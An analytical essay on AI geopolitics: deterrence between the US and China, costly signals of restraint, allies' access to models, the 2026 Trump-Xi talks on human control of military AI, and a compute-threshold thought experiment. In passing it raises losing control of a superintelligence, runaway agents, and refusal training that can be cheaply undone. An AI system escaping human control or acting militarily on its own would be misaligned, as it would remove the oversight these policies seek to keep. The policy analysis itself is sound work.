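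Suppose American hackers hide malware in the cooling systems of Chinese data centres so that they can shut the centres down if China begins an intelligence recursion. Chinese engineers find it. They now know that the United States can carry out its threat, but also that it could do so at any time, whatever China does. In the earlier formula, deterrence holds if (*c* − *e*)*H* > *B*. If the discovery raises *c* from 0.5 to 0.8 and *e* from 0.1 to 0.2, *c* − *e* grows from 0.4 to 0.6 and the threat works better. If *e* rises to 0.5 instead of 0.2, *c* − *e* shrinks to 0.3 and the threat works worse.

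Rivals have some reason to distrust promises of this kind. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and inspectors repeatedly reported that it was complying, but the United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's weapons programmes in 2003, and NATO bombed his forces in 2011. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their arsenal. Both promises failed because a government or its circumstances had changed, so these cases are better evidence that promises matter than that strong threats undermine promises.

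A government can ease the dilemma by choosing punishments that it cannot impose at will. Sanctions that take effect only after an outside inspector reports a violation would raise *c* without raising *e* much. But these sanctions would be slower and milder than sabotage, so they may not be enough against a rival that expects superintelligence within months.

### A lead that looks like a bid for domination

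The Pentagon's 2005 strategy expected a lasting American lead to dissuade rivals from competing. Robert Jervis had explained in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how such a lead might instead encourage them to compete. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe, and when they respond, everyone can end up worse off. Jervis thought the severity of this security dilemma depended on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether other states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

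AI does badly on the second test because a model that finds software flaws for a defender to repair can also find them for an attacker. Even a purely defensive use can alarm a rival. If the United States used its lead to make its own networks almost impossible to break into, China would lose some of its ability to retaliate.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply this reasoning in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They warn that the United States could lose a race to build superintelligence, that the race could cause a war, and that humans could lose control of the winning system. Judging by China's public statements and conduct, they doubt that it is racing yet. Neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. But if Chinese leaders become convinced that the United States is racing, they may feel compelled to race too.

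The evidence about China's intentions is thin, because a government that was racing would have good reason to hide it. But even if there is only a fair chance that China has not decided to race, an American government that loudly declares a race risks pushing China into one.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would make the world safer because the leader could slow down at the most dangerous moment, use some of its lead to work on safety, and negotiate rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this would require China to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking. The United States would then have to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. Its government would also have to care about safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American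 monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

The point about political will is the hardest to answer. A country with a six-month lead can use three of those months for safety work, but a president who has told voters that whoever wins the AI race wins everything will find it awkward to give up half the lead.

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should share its safety research, even without an agreement. During the Cold War, it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, and sharing signals that a country does not want a race. Sharing could also remove one reason to rush in Tan's model, where a state deploys early because it trusts its rival's engineers less than its own.

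But safety research is harder to separate from progress in AI capabilities than a lock is from a warhead. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI safer, and it then helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT. A government that relies on its lead to dissuade a rival would give away some of that lead by sharing its safety research.

### Allies who want a copy

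Assurance conflicts most directly with denial of inputs. A government that wants to keep a model from its rivals should store it in few places, while an ally wants a copy that nobody can take away. Suppose each site that holds the weights has a 3 per cent chance each year that they will be stolen. The annual risk of at least one theft is 14 per cent with five sites and 46 per cent with twenty. Allies could instead use the model over the internet, without extra copies, but then they could lose access overnight, as many did in June 2026.

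Withholding the model from allies also has risks and does not necessarily reduce leaks, because allies that feel unprotected may build their own. If six allies ran less well-guarded frontier projects, each with a 10 per cent annual risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 47 per cent. The stolen models would probably be weaker than the leader's, so comparing only the chances of theft somewhat overstates the risk of withholding.

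A secure lead can also calm allies. Japan and South Korea would presumably rather have the United States ahead of China than behind it, and both could have built nuclear weapons but have relied on the American guarantee instead. But China sees the same lead, so allies near China also have to worry that the lead could provoke a preventive war in their region.

Reassuring a rival can unsettle allies. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing ballistic missiles without first consulting the European governments that relied on them. Margaret Thatcher flew to Camp David the next month to make sure the American guarantee still stood. A promise by the United States to limit its AI could similarly alarm countries that rely on that AI for defence.

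### How a leader could show restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could keep its lead and still convince rivals that they would survive it. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten another country's existence, even if AI made it easy to do so. They doubt that AI will necessarily bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to lastingly impose its will on all others. But a rival might start a preventive war merely because it fears such an advantage, and that war would do the United States immense harm even if it won.

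Restraint is hard to prove for two reasons. First, a promise has to hold after AI has made the country far stronger, when penalties that look severe today may look trivial. Forfeiting a trillion dollars would hurt less if AI had made the economy ten times larger. Second, intentions can shift, because new governments take office and leaders change as they gain power. If each of two elections brought a 20 per cent chance of an aggressive government, even a sincere president's promise would have only a 64 per cent chance of outlasting both.

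Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, acts that show a state's intent because a state with other intentions would find them too burdensome. The four kinds differ in when the state bears the burden and whether its later conduct affects it.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
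| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a centre for research on making models obey rules | An aggressive leader would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Paying the centre's staff every year | An aggressive leader would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for restraint | Depositing AI chips in another country | The deposit may be too small |

Their formal model shows why a leader cannot prove its restraint by spending money that it would lose whatever it did later. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. After seeing the leader's signal, the rival decides whether to start a preventive war. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war, and domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive leader would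 pay up to 120, because peace would also give it the chance to dominate later. The aggressive leader would therefore pay any sum that the restrained leader would.

If a penalty is imposed only after domination and exceeds 100, even an aggressive leader does better to hold back. Both kinds of leader would accept such a penalty, so the rival does not learn which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know. It is hard to find anyone who could enforce the penalty. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei which suggests that fear of public disapproval can make reassurances credible, but they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy if the country seemed to gain from it.

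"Foreclosure guarantees" remove an option altogether. The United States might build AI that lacks the most threatening abilities, or AI that has them but refuses to use them against other countries, even if its operator orders it to. A rival that was certain of this would have no reason to fear those abilities.

It would be very hard to make the rival certain. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo the training. The rival would need proof about every AI system it knew of and proof that no secret ones existed. A compliant model might still help build a successor without the limits. It might also invent a weapon during ordinary research, and that weapon would work without the AI. Guarantees covering all these routes could rule out much useful science.

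Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining several weaker measures. The last three measures in the table are speculative, and Patell and Guest do not expect the United States to accept them today.

| Measure | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Regular talks in which officials keep stating the same peaceful aims | Talk is cheap |
| Model specifications | A developer's written rules telling its models to respect sovereignty | Models do not always follow the rules |
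| Hardware limits | Chips that prevent AI from acquiring certain abilities | The technology may take several years |
| Personnel | Appointing commanders with a record of restraint | Foreigners may not notice, and people change |
| Rules for government use | Audits whenever an agency removes a model's safeguards | Adds only a little friction |
| Secret weapons programmes | Telling more members of Congress about AI-derived weapons | May suggest that such weapons are close |
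| War powers | Requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Covert or very short attacks may escape the rule |
| Escrow | Keeping AI chips in a country that can seize them, while using them remotely | A dominant United States might take them back |
| Active shields | Missiles that shut down if they enter a rival's airspace | They must make up most of the arsenal |
| Automatic degradation | A switch that cuts power to military data centres after an American first strike | An enemy might trick the switch |

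The wording of a law can determine whether the war powers measure has any effect. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An attack carried out by AI and drones in one afternoon could fall outside that definition on both counts.

Automatic punishment has a precedent. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran let any participant start a process that would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop it. Britain, France and Germany used this process in 2025, and the sanctions returned. But they used it against a much weaker country, whereas automatic degradation would have to work against the strongest state in the world.

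A rival is easier to reassure when it is unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the rival considers domination five times as bad as a preventive war, so it attacks if it thinks domination is more than 20 per cent likely. If it is sure the United States will gain the advantage, it will hold back only if it thinks the chance of the United States abusing it is no more than 20 per cent. Suppose instead that it sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so. It then puts the chance of a US advantage at 30 per cent, and will hold back unless it thinks abuse is more than 67 per cent likely. The rival may also expect to catch up in a few years, in which case it only has to trust the US promise of restraint until then.

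This reassurance is weakest when a state needs it most, because each step toward superintelligence removes some of the doubt.

### From September to Shenzhen

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development while keeping democracies ahead. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating globally, but he committed Anthropic only to the first of these.

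The two parts of the proposal signal different things to China. A slower pace would reduce the danger of losing control, a danger China shares. Keeping democracies ahead would mean China agreeing to stay second. In the moratorium game by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard was harder to persuade to pause than the leader. A company's promise also cannot bind the American government, yet China may hold the government responsible for what companies do. Patell and Guest cite a study of Chinese military researchers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which made the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

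China's government was willing to discuss the shared danger. On his visit to Washington later that month, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, according to the Chinese account reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). But China was also courting other countries with open-source AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), which suggests that it had not accepted second place.

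Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first session during trade talks that September. After the summit, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council promised one "in November 2026".

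On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

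Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting despite friction over the new American chip rule. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. This is broader, at least in words, than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to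 keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The leaders thus discussed AI in November, as both governments had promised. It is unclear whether their officials also held a separate session or exchanged testing methods.

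By Patell and Guest's standards, most of this is cheap talk, because a state gives up nothing by making a spoken understanding and loses little by breaking it. Regular meetings are still useful, because negotiators need them to arrange commitments that require more sacrifice, and because the meetings give each side a chance to notice when the other's intentions change.

The incident channel could be more useful if governments used it to explain runaway agents. But a government that reports an accident admits responsibility for it. If it expects punishment either way, it may prefer to stay silent and hope the victim never traces the intrusion. The channel would work better if each side promised to respond more mildly to accidents that the other reported quickly.

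America's allies had less reason to be pleased. Trump described the guardrails as an arrangement for "the two of us". In the same briefing, KJZZ reports, he said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. His own administration had been encouraging allies to rely on American AI, and a ban would leave them further from the data centres that run it. It would also rule out the escrow idea, which needs American chips abroad. Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar.

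### One threat and three audiences

Suppose the leading country announces that it will disable any AI project, anywhere, that uses more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model. An H100 chip can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a project would need about 290,000 of them running for 100 days to reach the threshold. That is about a tenth of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power. This threat is much clearer than one to act against "superintelligence", and large data centres are hard to hide.

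The rival will first ask whether the leader will obey its own rule. If the leader will not, its announcement amounts to ordering the rival to stay behind. Suppose the rival values crossing the threshold at 50 (*B*) and fears a punishment of 100 (*H*). It expects a 70 per cent chance of punishment if it crosses and a 30 per cent chance if it does not, because the leader might mistake an innocent data centre for a violation or find another excuse to punish it. The left side of the deterrence formula is then (0.7 − 0.3) × 100 = 40, which is less than 50, so the rival goes ahead with the project and tries to hide it.

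Either of two additions could make the threat work. If neutral inspectors could confirm that the rival was below the threshold, its fear of a mistaken attack might fall to 10 per cent. The left side would then rise to 60, which would be enough. The leader could also accept the same limit and let the inspectors into its own data centres. The rival would then have less need to catch up, so *B* might fall to 30, and even the original 40 would be enough. The inspectors should report only whether a site complies, because a full description of the rival's data centres would also identify targets for an attack.

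An ally would welcome a limit on the rival but notice that "any project" includes its own. On the earlier figures for a national model, building one is worthwhile if the ally puts the annual chance of losing access to American AI above 8 per cent. The announcement does not lower that chance, and the leader would now consider the ally's alternative illegal. The rival might also retaliate against data centres on the ally's territory.

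To keep the ally from building anyway, the leader could promise six months' notice before any cut-off, store a copy of its best model in the ally's country, and consult the ally before an attack. These measures would have to bring the ally's estimate below 8 per cent. The leader's acceptance of the limit might make them less effective, since the ally may fear that the leader is giving up its advantage. The ally would want the inspectors' findings about the rival as much as the leader does.

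A third state, friendly with both powers and allied to neither, would notice that neither had consulted it. If its data centres rent computing power to the rival, they could become targets. If the leader bombs a weak country's project but only protests when a nuclear-armed rival crosses the threshold, the third state will conclude that it needs nuclear weapons or a powerful protector. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, which could give many governments reason to watch how the leader enforces the rule.

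The third state would have less to fear if the leader applied one rule to everyone and gave the owner of a suspicious site 60 days to explain it before taking action. A promise of access to advanced models for medicine and industry would also make it less costly to stay below the limit. Some of these additions help one audience at another's expense:

| Added commitment | Rival | Ally | Third state |
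|---|---|---|---|
| The leader obeys the limit | Has less need to catch up | May fear a weaker protector | Sees one rule for all |
| Neutral inspectors visit every large data centre | Has less fear of a mistaken attack | Learns whether the rival has complied | Can prove that its sites are innocent |
| The ally gets a copy of the best model | Faces a stronger opposing bloc, but has another place to steal from | Depends less on the leader | May ask for the same |
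| The leader gives 60 days' warning | Can explain the project, or move it | Has time to object | Has time to appeal |

Inspection helps with all three audiences, but it will become harder. If developers halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, in three years a project could match today's threshold with about 36,000 chips, which are much easier to hide. The leader would have to keep lowering the limit. Each time it did, countries that had kept to the old limit would have more reason to doubt that holding back would keep them safe.
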